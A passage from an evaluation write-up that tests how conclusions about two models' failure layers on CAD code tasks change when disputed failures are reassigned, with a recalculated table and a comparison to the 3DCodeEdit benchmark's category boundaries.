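A final check is to move disputed categories to another layer and recalculate the totals. This shows whether a conclusion depends on one debatable assignment, but not whether the layers correspond to real abilities.

Suppose that 6 of model A's L1 failures and 2 of model B's are wrong values that the model had to calculate from another dimension. These could move to L3. Suppose also that 2 of model A's L4 failures and 5 of model B's resemble the motor cap, where the model may simply have misunderstood how `.hole()` works. These could move to L2. The table shows one change at a time.

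| Assignment | L3–L4 rate, A | L3–L4 rate, B | L3–L4 share, A | L3–L4 share, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 8% | 25% | 67% |
| Calculated values moved to L3 | 16% | 10% | 40% | 83% |
| Misused holes moved to L2 | 8% | 3% | 20% | 25% |

The first change leaves the shift in shares intact. The second almost removes it and makes model B's improvement in L3–L4 look much larger. A team with these results should not claim that model B has reached a ceiling until it knows why the holes went wrong.

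*3DCodeEdit* has a similar boundary. It puts a failure under program comprehension if dependent parameters distort the edit, and under geometric foresight if a parameter changes the shape in an unintended way. These two kinds of failure make up 8.5% and 7.3% of all failures across configurations. Overall, geometric foresight accounts for about 31% of failures and program comprehension for 29%. Moving the unintended shape changes to program comprehension would put geometric foresight at 23% and program comprehension at 37%, while moving the dependent-parameter failures to geometric foresight would make the split 39% and 21%. The paper gives these finer counts only for all 76 configurations together, so readers can't check how either move would affect the shift between weak and strong models.
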